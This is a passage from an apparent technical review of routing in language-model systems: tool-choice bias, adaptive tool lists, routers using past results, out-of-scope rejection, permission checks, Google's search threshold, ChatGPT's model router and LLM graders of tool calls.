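Shuffling the list for each request spreads the effect of position evenly across services. To reduce service bias, Blankenstein and colleagues had a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, list every tool that could handle the request, and then picked one at random. On 1,000 test requests with eight candidate tools each, 99.6% of the tools Qwen3-14B listed were suitable, and it listed 88.6% of the suitable tools. For GPT-4.1 mini, the method cut service bias from 0.338 to 0.108 and position bias from 0.422 to 0.079.

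Random choice makes sense only if the tools are interchangeable. The researchers judged them interchangeable from their descriptions, using GPT-4 and their own inspection, so some services may have been more reliable than others. A router with a record of past results could send more requests to a better service, while random choice would give it only an equal share.

### How many tools to show

An agent with hundreds of tools can't easily show all of them to the model. At about 200 tokens per description, 100 tools would add 20,000 tokens to the prompt. A search program usually ranks the tools by how well they match the request and shows the model only the first few. A longer list is more likely to include the right tool, but it also gives the model more wrong ones to choose from.

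In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that a longer list is more likely to include the right tool even if a program fills it at random. Suppose $R$ of $N$ tools would work and the list shows $K$. The chance that a random list includes at least one working tool is

$$P_{\mathrm{rand}} = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-R}{K}}{\binom{N}{K}},$$

which is simply $K/N$ if only one tool would work. If the real lists include a working tool with frequency $P_{\mathrm{obs}}$, their score is

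$$\mathrm{BoR} = \log_2\frac{P_{\mathrm{obs}}}{P_{\mathrm{rand}}}.$$

BoR stands for Bits-over-Random, and each extra bit means the lists do twice as well relative to chance. In a test with 370 tools, lists of 20 included the right tool for 87.5% of requests, and lists of 50 did so for 90.8%. Random lists of the same lengths would have included it for 5.4% and 13.5%. The longer lists therefore scored only about 2.7 bits, compared with 4.0 for the shorter ones, even though they included the right tool slightly more often.

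This score can't determine the best list length by itself. Doubling the length lowers the score by one bit if the success rate stays the same, and the success rate would have to double to make up for that. A rate above 50% can't double, so if the top-ranked tool is right more than half the time, a list of one always scores highest, however many requests it fails.

Repantis and colleagues instead used the same idea to train a small program that varies the length of the list. It goes down the ranked tools one at a time and uses their match scores to decide when to stop. The reward is $\log_2(N/K)$ if the list of $K$ tools out of $N$ includes the right one and zero otherwise, minus a small penalty for each step. With 500 tools, finding the right one in a list of three earns 7.4 bits before the penalty, while finding it in a list of 100 earns 2.3. The program learns to stop early when the best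 match is clear and to continue otherwise.

On the 370-tool test, these adaptive lists averaged 7.4 tools and included the right one for 90.3% of requests, nearly matching the fixed lists of 50. With a better ranking method, however, fixed lists of five tools included the right one for 97.5% of requests, compared with 85.0% for adaptive lists, which averaged only 1.4 tools.

On another benchmark, ToolBench, fixed lists of five also did slightly better than adaptive lists, by 64.7% to 61.9%. Repantis and colleagues defined a hard request as one where the right tool ranked between sixth and twentieth, so a list of five could never include it. The adaptive lists found the right tool for 16.7% of the hard requests on ToolBench, a result the paper emphasises.

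Another experiment tested whether shorter lists help a model choose. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to pick exactly one tool from each list for 120 requests.

| List | Average length | Right tool shown | Chosen when shown | Chosen overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one tool | 1.0 | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| Adaptive | 2.2 | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| Always five tools | 5.0 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

Claude chose more accurately from adaptive lists when they included the right tool. But adaptive lists left out the right tool more often, and probably on the harder requests, so the accuracies in the fourth column are for different sets of requests. Overall, Claude made about two more correct choices out of 120 when it was always shown five tools.

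The difference is clearer on requests where the right tool ranked second to fifth. The paper reports that Claude chose correctly 76.8% of the time from adaptive lists and 60.9% from lists of five. But the first figure excludes the 38% of these requests where the adaptive list didn't include the right tool. If those count as failures, Claude chose correctly about 48% of the time with adaptive lists and 61% with lists of five.

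Repantis and colleagues argue that the length of the tool list should vary with the request, and that developers should measure separately whether the list included the right tool, whether the model chose it and whether the call worked. Their results support the separate measurements better than they support shorter lists, although the adaptive lists did save tokens. The researchers present their program as a way to test the score, not as a finished product.

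The test also required Claude to pick a tool every time, so it could not decline. The right tool was missing from 16% of the five-tool lists and 23% of the adaptive ones, and the model should then say so or ask for more tools. These cases may be especially hard to recognise, because a program that ranks tools by similarity tends to fill the list with similar but wrong tools, like the Nintendo tool in the PlayStation example.

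## Giving a separate router a record of past results

In those tests, models chose tools by reading descriptions of them, which don't show how well each tool has worked before. A developer can record each tool's past results and give them to a separate router. ChatGPT has used a separate router to choose between models, and most research on these routers is also about choosing between models, agents or whole services rather than single tools.

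### Learning from early runs

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agent Routing from Early Experience*, studied the choice between a language model that answers directly and an agent that searches and reasons over many steps. Their router, BoundaryRouter, works as follows:

1. Before launch, both systems answer the same small set of questions. A memory stores each question, both answers and the time each system took. It doesn't store the correct answers, which a new service usually lacks.
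2. When a new question arrives, a search program finds the stored questions most similar to it in wording and meaning.
3. A routing model reads the new question and the retrieved records. It has to compare them, judge which system did better on each stored question, look for a pattern and then choose.

In the paper's example, both systems answered a factual multiple-choice question correctly, but the model took 2.1 seconds and the agent took 123.9. A router that retrieves this record has good reason to send similar questions to the model. When the two stored answers differ, the router has to determine which one is right, and that can be as hard as answering the question.

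The test used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and research tasks from GAIA. GPT-4o gave the direct answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 ran the agent. The correct route was whichever system got the answer right, the faster one if both did, and the agent if neither did. As long as GPT-4o is faster, the agent is the correct route exactly when GPT-4o gets the answer wrong on its own, which is the definition of tool need.

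The table gives accuracy and average time per question. The first row covers the 87 questions in the memory, and the second covers paraphrases of them.

| Questions | Model only | Agent only | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored in the memory | 53%, 4 s | 77%, 265 s | 71%, 102 s |
| Paraphrased | 54%, 2 s | 79%, 170 s | 71%, 93 s |
| New | 64%, 5 s | 87%, 232 s | 77%, 92 s |

The paper reports a time saving of 60.6% compared with the agent, which matches the result for the new questions only. Across all three sets, the saving was about 57%.

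On the new questions, nearly all of the router's gain over the model came from GAIA, where accuracy rose from 23% to 57%. On MMLU it rose only from 86.0% to 87.7%, although the agent scored 98.2%. By the published figures, a rule that sent every GAIA question to the agent and every MMLU question to the model would have scored about 79% on the new questions and taken 138 seconds per question. The router was faster than that rule but slightly less accurate.

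Wang and colleagues also compared their router with two simpler versions. One received only a short description of each system, and the other received the retrieved records but had to choose without reasoning. Each score below is the average of four F1 scores, one for each system on each question source. F1 is high only if the router sends a system most of the questions that system should get and few others.

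| Routing model | Questions | Descriptions only | Records | Records and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Stored | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | New | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Stored | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | New | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Stored | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | New | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

The paper states that the full method was best on new questions for all three models, but in this table that is true only of GPT-5. (Another table in the paper gives Gemini 0.61 and Claude 0.47 on the same questions, without explaining the difference.)

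The records helped much more when the memory already contained the question. Across 14 routing models, the F1 score for picking out the MMLU questions that required the agent ranged from 0.60 to 0.89 on stored questions, but from 0 to 0.38 on new ones. A memory of 87 questions seems to have done little to help the routers predict which new MMLU questions GPT-4o would get wrong.

### Too little information or poor reasoning

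BoundaryRouter's memory contains no scores. *Agent-as-a-Router* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a router improves when it has them. The router, Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose one of eight models for each of 2,919 coding tasks of nine kinds, such as fixing bugs and writing tests.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Always use Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.83 |
| Sonnet chooses from the prompt alone | 41.41 |
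| Sonnet also knows the kind of task | 41.18 |
| Sonnet also sees each model's past scores by kind of task | 47.74 |
| Lookup table of the best past model for each kind | 47.50 |
| Hindsight best | 57.00 |

The past scores came from 7,080 other tasks and gave the router information it can't learn from the text of a task. Opus had the highest average overall, but on writing tests it scored 39% and Qwen3-Max scored 83%.

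Since only the information changed, Zhou and colleagues conclude that an "information deficit" had limited the router more than weak reasoning had. Consistent with this, the five versions of Qwen3.5 they trained as routers all scored between 46.2 and 46.7, though they ranged in size from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters.

But the lookup table does no reasoning, and it scored within a quarter of a point of Sonnet with the same statistics. The experiment shows that the statistics were valuable, not that Sonnet reasoned well about them. The statistics also closed only about 40% of the gap between Sonnet's first score and the hindsight best. The rest of the gap depends on differences between tasks of the same kind. The router may lack information about those differences or reason badly about them, or they may be partly luck.

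Without statistics, Sonnet was also an unusually weak router, scoring lower than a fixed policy of always using Opus. Given the same prompt, also without statistics, six of the other seven models scored higher than Sonnet, and Qwen3.5-Plus reached 46.87. Those six may have known more about the candidate models or judged the tasks better. Opus, the strongest coder on average, was the worst router, at 39.27.

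Other kinds of information helped less reliably. Showing the router three past tasks with every model's score raised the results of four routing models and lowered those of the other four. In another test, seven models could look up similar earlier tasks in a memory that grew as they worked. Two scored higher than they had with the prompt alone and five scored lower, with GPT-5.4 falling from 45.91 to 40.95. The table of statistics may have worked better because an average over hundreds of tasks is more dependable than a few individual results.

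In Zhou and colleagues' own system, ACRouter, a small trained model and a set of rules vote on the choice, using the past averages and the ten most similar earlier tasks. The system then runs the resulting code where possible, estimates its quality and stores the estimate for later decisions. ACRouter scored 49.98 at a cost of $13.21, while always using Opus cost $34.02.

ACRouter solved 62.5% of a set of longer programming tasks unlike those used to develop it, compared with 57.1% for Opus. Using simple classifiers trained on the original tasks to choose a model solved only 9% to 21%, less than the 31% from choosing at random. However, in a later run GPT-5.4 solved 75.0% without a router and cost less. The paper reports 176 tasks in this test, but many of the other percentages are possible only with a different total, such as 112, so GPT-5.4 may not have been tested on the same tasks.

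### Whether the lesson applies to tools

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the same approach would work for choosing tools, but they did not test it. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, offers more direct evidence from 256 invented tasks, each with two interchangeable tools. In a log of at least 180 runs per tool, one tool succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. The previous run had used the better tool, which had failed by chance. When their memory held only an irrelevant note, eleven current models chose the worse tool for the next run 0.4% of the time. Models can evidently use a record of tool reliability when it is this clear.

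That rate rose to 11.6% when the note was a lesson that the same model had written about the failed run, even though the full log was still in the prompt. Six of the eleven models accounted for most of the effect. The effect was much smaller when the log included a statement that failures were independent. Without that statement, a model could reasonably suspect that the tool had just broken. The rate fell to 3.1% when a different instruction for writing lessons allowed the model to say that nothing needed to change.

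In *ToolMem* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2025), the tools were AI models that generate text or images. Summaries of each tool's past strengths and weaknesses helped an agent pick the best tool more often, by 21 and 24 percentage points on two benchmarks. But raw examples of past results made the agent worse at predicting the scores of five of the six text tools, and nearly doubled its error for three of them.

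These experiments compare tools that do the same job. It is harder to use past results to decide whether to use a tool at all. Wu and colleagues' search tests showed that the same tool can help one model and harm another, so a developer would have to collect the record again after each change of model. The answering model's preferences are not a safe substitute for a record. *Choosing Before Acting* (2026) reports many decision points where the tool a model prefers is not the one with the higher success rate.

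### Declining when no specialist fits

A record of which option works best doesn't help when none of the options fits. Srun, Adnan and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPT*, built a router that can turn down every specialist and send the request to a general service instead. Each specialist has a short description, and a retrieval model scores how well the request matches each one. The router doesn't use the top score directly, but measures how far it stands out from the rest:

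$$g(q) = \max_i s_i(q) - \operatorname{median}_i s_i(q),$$

where $s_i(q)$ is specialist $i$'s score for request $q$. The request goes to the top specialist only if this gap exceeds a threshold. With $K$ specialists, the threshold is

$$T(K) = c_0 + c_1 \ln K.$$

The researchers used 100 off-topic requests to set the constants $c_0$ and $c_1$ for each retrieval model. For every pool size from three to eight, they found the value that 90% of the off-topic gaps fell below, then fitted the curve to those six values.

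An invented example shows why the threshold has to rise with the number of specialists. Suppose $c_0$ and $c_1$ are both 0.1, so the threshold for three specialists is 0.21, and a customer asks about a credit card offer. The algebra, anatomy and astronomy specialists score 0.42, 0.30 and 0.25. The gap is 0.12, so the request correctly goes to the general service. The developer then adds 11 more specialists, including one for marketing that scores 0.60 because the request mentions an offer. If the median is still 0.30, the gap is now 0.30. Under the old threshold, the request would go to the marketing specialist, but $T(14)$ is 0.36, so it stays with the general service.

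Adding specialists makes it more likely that an off-topic request will match one by accident. If each unsuitable specialist independently has a 3.5% chance of passing a fixed threshold, an off-topic request will match at least one about 10% of the time with three specialists and 39% of the time with 14.

Srun and colleagues measured an even larger change, using specialists in academic subjects and 300 off-topic requests, half of them about banking. With three specialists and a threshold set for that number, the retrieval model Qwen3-Reranker-4B wrongly sent eight of these requests to a specialist. With 14 specialists and the same threshold, it sent 161. The adjusted threshold reduced this to 58, while the number of on-topic questions that reached the right specialist fell only from 1,157 to 1,141 out of 1,400.

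The next table compares retrieval models that use the adjusted threshold with language models that read all the descriptions and can answer that none fits. It gives the percentage of requests each model sent to the right place.

| Router | Type | 3 specialists | 8 specialists | 14 specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Reranker-4B | Retrieval | 97.5 | 87.6 | 81.4 |
| Qwen3-Reranker-8B | Retrieval | 87.5 | 90.1 | 82.5 |
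| bge-large-en-v1.5 | Retrieval | 91.7 | 82.8 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | Language model | 96.3 | 92.6 | 86.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Language model | 88.7 | 84.4 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Language model | 77.7 | 73.9 | 66.2 |

With 14 specialists, the most accurate router was Qwen3 32B, which reasons at length before choosing. Qwen3-Reranker-8B was about four points less accurate but roughly 30 times faster. Some language models rarely sent off-topic requests to the general service. Llama 3.1 8B did so for only 26% of them, while every retrieval model did so for more than 70%. Overall accuracy only partly reflects this difference, especially with 14 specialists, because off-topic requests made up less than a fifth of that test, compared with half of the test with three specialists.

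Language models can also lose accuracy because of the format of their replies. Phi-4 did poorly with three specialists, partly because it often added an explanation to its choice, and the researchers counted those replies as wrong. Zhou and Chan (2026) found a much larger effect in *Runtime Burden Allocation for Structured LLM Routing in Agentic Expert Systems*. A Llama model picked the right route out of four for about 82% of requests when it wrote out a full record, but for 23% when it had to reply in a compressed code.

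Banking requests are easy to tell apart from academic subjects, so this was an easier test than the PlayStation question with its Nintendo tool. Srun and colleagues also tested six of the retrieval models on nine medical specialties without refitting the constants. The models rejected 74% to 99% of the outside questions but sent only 36% to 66% of the medical questions to the right specialty. The gaps for on-topic and off-topic requests also move closer together as the pool grows, and no threshold can separate them once they overlap heavily.

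### Checking permission before acting

A specialist can match a request and still be the wrong route if the user lacks permission for what they ask. In *Route Before Response*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) designed a router called RouteBR for this problem in a bank-like customer service. A language model reads the request and proposes one of five services, along with the account or fund involved. The model doesn't see the rules or the customer's current status.

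Ordinary code then applies the rules to that status and checks that the account or fund exists. If both checks pass, the request goes ahead. Otherwise the code asks for clarification, postpones the request, hands it to a person or rejects it. The model also lists its second and third choices, but the router never uses them when a rule blocks the first, so it can't replace a blocked transaction with another service that is allowed.

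Cao and colleagues report two error rates. The false dispatch rate is the share of requests that go ahead among those that should stop, and the false block rate is the share that stop among those that should go ahead. As with irrelevance tests, a good score on one means little without the other. When they disabled the code that identifies accounts and funds, RouteBR made no false dispatches on one set of 40 cases, but blocked all 22 requests that should have gone ahead.

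The main test compared RouteBR with two versions in which the model decided everything itself. All three used DeepSeek V4 Pro. The third column covers 40 pairs of identical requests where a change in status, such as losing a permission, changes the correct outcome.

| System | Right outcome | Both in pair right | False dispatches | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without the rules | 41.0% | 10.0% | 127 of 166 | 2 of 114 |
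| Model with the rules in its prompt | 95.5% | 100% | 1 of 166 | 2 of 114 |
| RouteBR | 97.5% | 92.5% | 0 of 166 | 1 of 114 |

Without the rules, the model named the right service 94% of the time but forwarded most of the forbidden requests. Putting the rules in the prompt nearly eliminated this error. The two-point difference between the model with the rules in its prompt and RouteBR could easily be chance, and the model did better than RouteBR on the pairs.

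RouteBR's zero is also less informative than it looks, because its code applies the same rules that define the correct outcomes. The code's practical advantage is that it applies each rule the same way every time and records which rule decided the case, whereas a model can misapply a rule. This should matter most when users try to persuade the system to ignore a rule, but the researchers modelled their 600 invented scenarios on common customer requests, not on such attempts.

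Six models worked about equally well inside RouteBR on a separate set of 160 cases. None made a false dispatch, and their false block rates ranged from zero for Qwen3.8 Max to 6.6% for GPT-5.2.

Neither error count includes requests sent to the wrong service, RouteBR's most common failure. In the main test, this happened to seven of the 114 requests that should have gone ahead, usually because the model confused analysing an account with looking up information. The permission check could not catch these errors because the customer was also allowed to use the wrong service.

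## Two deployed routers: Google's search threshold and ChatGPT's model switch

Unlike the experimental routers in the previous section, Google's and OpenAI's were part of widely used products. Google's router determined whether to search the web, and OpenAI's selected either a fast model or a slower reasoning model to answer. Both companies have since moved most of these decisions to the model or the user.

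### A score and a threshold

Google released dynamic retrieval on 31 October 2024, as part of a search feature for developers who build on its Gemini models. Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick (2024) explain in *Gemini API and Google AI Studio now offer Grounding with Google Search* that not every request justifies the cost and delay of a search. With dynamic retrieval on, Gemini scored each prompt from 0 to 1, with higher scores if a search was more likely to help. The system searched if the score reached a threshold, which was 0.3 unless the developer changed it.

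Google's guide for developers gave five examples of scores.

| Prompt | Score | Google's comment |
|---|---|---|
| Write a poem about peonies | 0.13 | No search needed |
| Suggest a toy for a two-year-old | 0.36 | No search needed |
| Give a recipe for an Asian-inspired guacamole | 0.55 | A search could help but may not be necessary |
| Explain a Google product and its billing | 0.72 | Search needed |
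| Who won the latest Formula 1 grand prix? | 0.97 | Search needed |

At the default threshold, Gemini would have searched for toy suggestions, although Google commented that the model could rely on its existing knowledge. A threshold of 0.4 would have prevented that search and kept the three searches listed below it in the table. The low default led to some needless searches but missed fewer useful ones.

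With dynamic retrieval, Gemini produced a score estimating how much a search would help, and the developer set the minimum score that triggered a search. The developers of a news service and a poetry app could therefore use the same scores with different thresholds.

### When 0.3 is the right threshold

Google's guide doesn't explain why the default was 0.3, but it is easy to work out when that value makes sense. Let $p$ be the probability that a search helps, $V$ the value of a search that does help, and $C$ the cost of searching, including the delay. A search gains $pV$ on average, so it is worthwhile when

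$$pV > C, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{C}{V}.$$

The best threshold is therefore $C/V$, so 0.3 is right for a developer if a search costs 30% of what a useful search is worth. Google charged $35 per 1,000 prompts that used search, or 3.5 cents each. Ignoring the delay, 0.3 was the right threshold if a useful search was worth about 11.7 cents. A medical service that valued a useful search at a dollar should have set the threshold at 0.035 and searched on almost every prompt. A trivia game that valued one at 5 cents should have set it at 0.7.

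This calculation assumes that a search never makes an answer worse, and the tests by Wu and colleagues showed that it often does. If a search has a probability $h$ of spoiling a good answer, at a loss of $L$, the condition becomes

$$pV - hL > C.$$

Suppose a search has a 10% chance of spoiling the answer, and a spoiled answer loses as much as a useful search gains. The threshold then rises from 0.3 to 0.4, so searching is no longer justified for the toy question.

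The scores also have to be calibrated, so that searching helps with 30% of the prompts that score 0.3 and 60% of those that score 0.6. Google said only that the score was higher when a search was more likely to help, and scores can rank prompts correctly but still be too high. If searching helped with only 15% of the prompts that scored 0.3, each of those searches would cost 3.5 cents and bring in about 1.75 cents on average. If it helped with 30% of the prompts that scored 0.6, the developer should have set the threshold at 0.6.

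Google advised developers to collect typical prompts, sort them by score and choose a threshold that suited their needs. Sorting shows how many prompts would trigger a search at each threshold, but not how many of those searches would help. To measure that, a developer would have to answer each prompt with and without a search, then find the score at which searching starts to improve answers enough to justify its cost. Neither the guide nor the announcement reports how often the scores were wrong.

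### Leaving the search to the model

Google's newer search tool, google_search, uses self-routing. According to Google's guide as of October 2026, the model judges from the prompt whether a search would improve the answer. If so, it writes one or more queries and answers from the results. The guide doesn't describe a score or threshold.

Developers therefore lost a simple way to ask for somewhat fewer searches. They can still prevent searching by leaving the tool out of a request, and they can monitor how often the model searches because the response lists its queries. Google no longer supplies the score, but developers could build a separate classifier and offer the tool only when the classifier's score is high enough. Commercial models differ so much in their search behavior that switching models could change both the answers and the bill.

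For Gemini 3 and later models, Google now charges for each search query instead of each prompt, at $14 per 1,000 after 5,000 free queries a month. If a useful search is still worth 11.7 cents, a single query at 1.4 cents is worthwhile when it has at least a 12% chance of helping. Three queries cost 4.2 cents, which raises the break-even probability to 36%. The developer can't calculate that probability in advance because the model decides how many queries to run.

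### The GPT-5 router

OpenAI released GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025 as a group of models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that quickly chose between them. The choice depended on the type of conversation, the complexity of the request, the need for tools and explicit instructions such as "think hard about this".

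The choice of model affected accuracy. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the reasoning model answered 55% correctly without web access and the fast model 46%.

OpenAI continuously trained the router on three signals from real use: when users switched models, how often they preferred each response, and measured correctness. Each signal rewards something different, and the system card's description of the router doesn't explain how OpenAI combined them.

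When a user gets a poor answer from the fast model and then selects the reasoning model, that is good evidence that the router chose wrongly. A switch from the reasoning model to the fast one suggests that the reasoning wasn't worth the wait. But at launch only paying users had a menu for choosing models, and someone who believes a wrong answer has no reason to switch. Learning from switches therefore corrects mainly the mistakes that paying users notice.

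Most people can judge whether an answer is clear more easily than whether it is true, so a router trained on their preferences could favour a model that writes well over one that gets more facts right. Their preferences may also not reflect how long each answer took, if they compare answers that are already complete.

Measured correctness requires a known answer or a reliable way to check one, so it is probably available for only some requests. It also doesn't account for how long an answer takes, so a router trained on correctness alone would choose the reasoning model wherever that model was even slightly more accurate. The answer-only rewards used to train models with tools have the same weakness.

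OpenAI also could not tell whether the fast model would have done as well unless it sometimes ran both models on the same request. The system card's description of the router includes no figure for how often the router chose the wrong model.

### The launch fault and the manual modes

The router stopped working for part of launch day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post reproduced by Willison (2025) that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result. Presumably the fast model answered questions that the router would normally send to the reasoning model.

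Altman also said that OpenAI was adjusting the "decision boundary", the point at which the router switched from one model to the other. This boundary served the same purpose as Google's threshold, but OpenAI set it for all ChatGPT users, who could only override the router's choice of model. Gemini developers could change the threshold themselves to adjust the balance between cost and quality.

Users complained about more than the fault. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reported that many felt they had lost control and some suspected OpenAI of deliberately misleading them. Users saw only the finished answer, so they could not easily tell whether a bad one came from a weak model or a bad routing decision. Altman promised to make it clearer which model was answering.

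According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, from 12 August users could choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking. Auto still used the router, and the other two bypassed it. Paying users had been able to select the reasoning model since launch, so the main change for them was that they could now select Fast as well. OpenAI still expected most people to want Auto.

### Better answers and longer waits

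The router greatly increased the use of reasoning. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, Altman said soon after launch that use of reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. These figures don't measure how many of the requests needed the extra reasoning.

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching for free users and for subscribers to Go, a low-cost plan. They now got GPT-5.2 Instant, the fast model, unless they selected Thinking from a menu. OpenAI said in its release notes that the purpose was to "maximize choice", although keeping the router as an option would have given users more choice.

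The Decoder, drawing on WIRED's reporting, gives two reasons that are more convincing. An unnamed source said that the router had reduced ChatGPT's number of daily users, because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. OpenAI told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience. Reasoning also costs more to run, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* presented the change as a way to save money. The Decoder gives no figure for the loss of daily users, so it is hard to say how much each reason mattered.

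OpenAI's later decisions support the explanation based on speed, since even people who used its reasoning model evidently disliked long waits. In January 2026, the company shortened the standard thinking time of that model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It made another small cut in February.

A router can improve answers and still leave users worse off if the improvement doesn't justify the longer wait, just as a search can help too little to be worth running. Suppose reasoning raises the chance of a right answer from 80% to 90% and adds a minute to the wait. For someone who would wait up to 20 minutes for a right answer, the ten-point improvement is worth two minutes, so reasoning is the better choice. For someone who would wait only five minutes, it is worth 30 seconds, so the fast model is better. Both people might type the same question,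 and a router that uses only the text can't then serve them both.

Users also notice the waits more easily than the benefits. If reasoning never spoils a right answer in this example, it corrects one answer in ten, and in the other nine cases the user waits an extra minute for the same result. Even in the tenth case, the user never sees the mistake that the fast model would have made. Training a router mainly on correctness would still reward using reasoning here, though the company might see its number of daily users fall.

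### Who still has automatic switching

Subscribers to Plus and to Pro, the most expensive individual plan, kept the router for another nine months. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* describes how it worked in June 2026. When a user selected Instant, ChatGPT could switch to the reasoning model for a complex request, unless the user had turned switching off. Automatic switches did not count towards the limit on manually selecting the reasoning model, so an unnecessary switch only made the user wait longer.

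In August 2026, OpenAI replaced these subscribers' separate fast and reasoning models with a single model, a plan it had stated in the GPT-5 system card. *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a slider that sets how much the model thinks before answering. Free users got a Think button for harder questions. The decision was now how long one model should think, and users could make it themselves.

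On 14 September, OpenAI retired automatic switching from Instant to Thinking for Plus and Pro. Paid individual plans therefore no longer include a general-purpose router, although ChatGPT can still switch automatically for safety. The table shows the position in October and November 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, *ChatGPT Business models and limits* and *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*.

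| Plan | Adds reasoning automatically? | Manual choices |
|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | No | Think button |
| Plus | No, except for safety | Instant, Medium, High |
| Pro | No, except for safety | The same, plus Extra High and Pro |
| Business | Yes, with a setting to control it | Instant to Pro |
| Enterprise and Edu | No, except in workspaces set up for medical routing | The levels that the workspace allows |

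Of these plans, only Business still lets ordinary requests trigger extra reasoning by default. That automatic reasoning may now use up part of the customer's reasoning allowance, so an unnecessary switch can waste allowance as well as time. In Enterprise and Edu workspaces, older models may still route requests automatically for safety or personal finance features.

In 2025, ChatGPT's router switched models for safety as well as difficulty, sending conversations that showed signs of acute distress to reasoning models. That October, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, reported that it handled such conversations as well as the reasoning model did, and began sending them to GPT-5 Instant so that users would get a helpful reply sooner. When OpenAI removed switching for difficulty, it kept switching for safety, perhaps because a person in distress is unlikely to think about which model to select.

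Some of the specialists Goldman interviewed in 2025 expected routers to last. Robert Nishihara, a co-founder of the AI company Anyscale, pointed out that a company can upgrade one model in a routed system without disturbing the rest. In ChatGPT, the advantages of a single model and a visible control seem to have outweighed this benefit, at least for individual subscribers.

Since April 2026, ChatGPT has also been able to automatically speed up its answers to common factual questions when it has a high-confidence answer ready and the user doesn't need a personalised one. Users can turn this off. GPT-6, which reached ChatGPT in October, can start answering while it is still thinking or using tools, then add what it finds. This lets users start reading sooner, so thinking about a question that turns out to be easy delays them less.

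## Language models as graders of tool choices

The documents that introduced Google's and OpenAI's routers give no error rates. A developer can estimate a router's error rate on live requests by having a grader judge each routing decision, but the estimate is only as reliable as the grader.

### Testing graders against a program

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested six graders on 3,808 invented workflows from fields such as IT support and contract management. Each workflow offers 8 to 19 tools, and its reference solution calls 2 to 5 of them. Each request has easy, medium and hard versions, and the harder ones are vaguer but have the same solution.

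Five models, from the small SmolLM3-3B to GPT-5.4, wrote tool calls without running them. The graders scored these calls twice, once with the reference solution in the prompt and once without it. Grading without a reference is closer to grading live requests. Every workflow requires at least two tools, so the study tests whether graders recognise the right tools, but not whether they recognise when a model should have answered directly.

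To check the graders, a program compared the same calls with the reference solution. It gave four scores between 0 and 1, for the choice of tools, the names of the arguments, the order of the calls and how many of the expected tools the model had called. If $E$ is the set of tools in the reference and $G$ is the set the model called, the score for tool choice is

$$p_{\text{tool}} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{|G \setminus E| + |E \setminus G|}{\max(|E|,1)}\right).$$

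The first term in the fraction counts extra tools and the second counts missing ones. Suppose the reference has two tools and the model calls both plus a third. One tool is extra and none is missing, so the score is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. If the model instead swaps one of the two for a different tool, one is extra and one is missing, so the score is 1 − 2/2 = 0.

The graders scored each of the same four qualities as 0, 0.5 or 1. A grader's alignment is 100% minus the average gap between its scores and the program's. If the grader gives tool choice a 1 and the program gives it a 0.5, the grader's alignment on that score is 50%.

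### How the graders did

Verma and colleagues report that all six graders scored between 77% and 82% on hard requests without a reference. That range is approximate, since individual results run from 69.0% to 84.6%, depending mostly on which model wrote the calls. Averaged over the five models that wrote calls, the graders' scores were close, at 77.9% to 79.7%, even though the graders ranged from an open model with 20 billion parameters to leading commercial ones. Combining the scores of all six did no better than using the best grader alone, which suggests that they made many of the same mistakes.

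The reference solution helped some graders and harmed others. Across all difficulty levels, it lowered GPT-5.4's alignment by 1.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 3.9. Most of Gemini's loss came from grading the order of calls, where its alignment fell from 80.4% to 64.2%. Verma and colleagues suggest that these graders penalised harmless departures from the reference order. But the program penalised those departures too, so penalising them should usually have brought the graders' scores closer to the program's.

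Their detailed examples show the opposite error. In one, about a cloud-computing budget, the first tool required a forecast that no earlier step had produced. Gemini flagged the problem when it graded without a reference. With the reference, it gave full marks for order on the grounds that the two tools were independent.

In another test, the researchers gave graders the reference for a different workflow. On hard requests, Gemini's alignment was 78.9% with either the right reference or the wrong one, which suggests it hardly used the content. But in the main results, Gemini's alignment was 82.2% with the right reference on what seem to be the same requests, so the content may have mattered more than this test suggests. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, did about as well with the wrong reference as with none.

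Letting QwQ-32B reason step by step before grading changed its alignment by at most 0.3 points across 24 comparisons. Detailed instructions had a larger effect. When Qwen3-32B graded Llama 3.3 70B's calls, a prompt that defined each of the four scores raised alignment by 4.8 to 6.5 points compared with a prompt that only named them. When QwQ-32B graded SmolLM3-3B's calls, the detailed prompt raised alignment by 3.9 points on easy requests but lowered it by 0.8 points on hard ones. The detailed prompt also listed things the grader should not penalise, such as placeholder values, so part of the gain may come from telling the grader how the program marks.

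### A grader that approves everything

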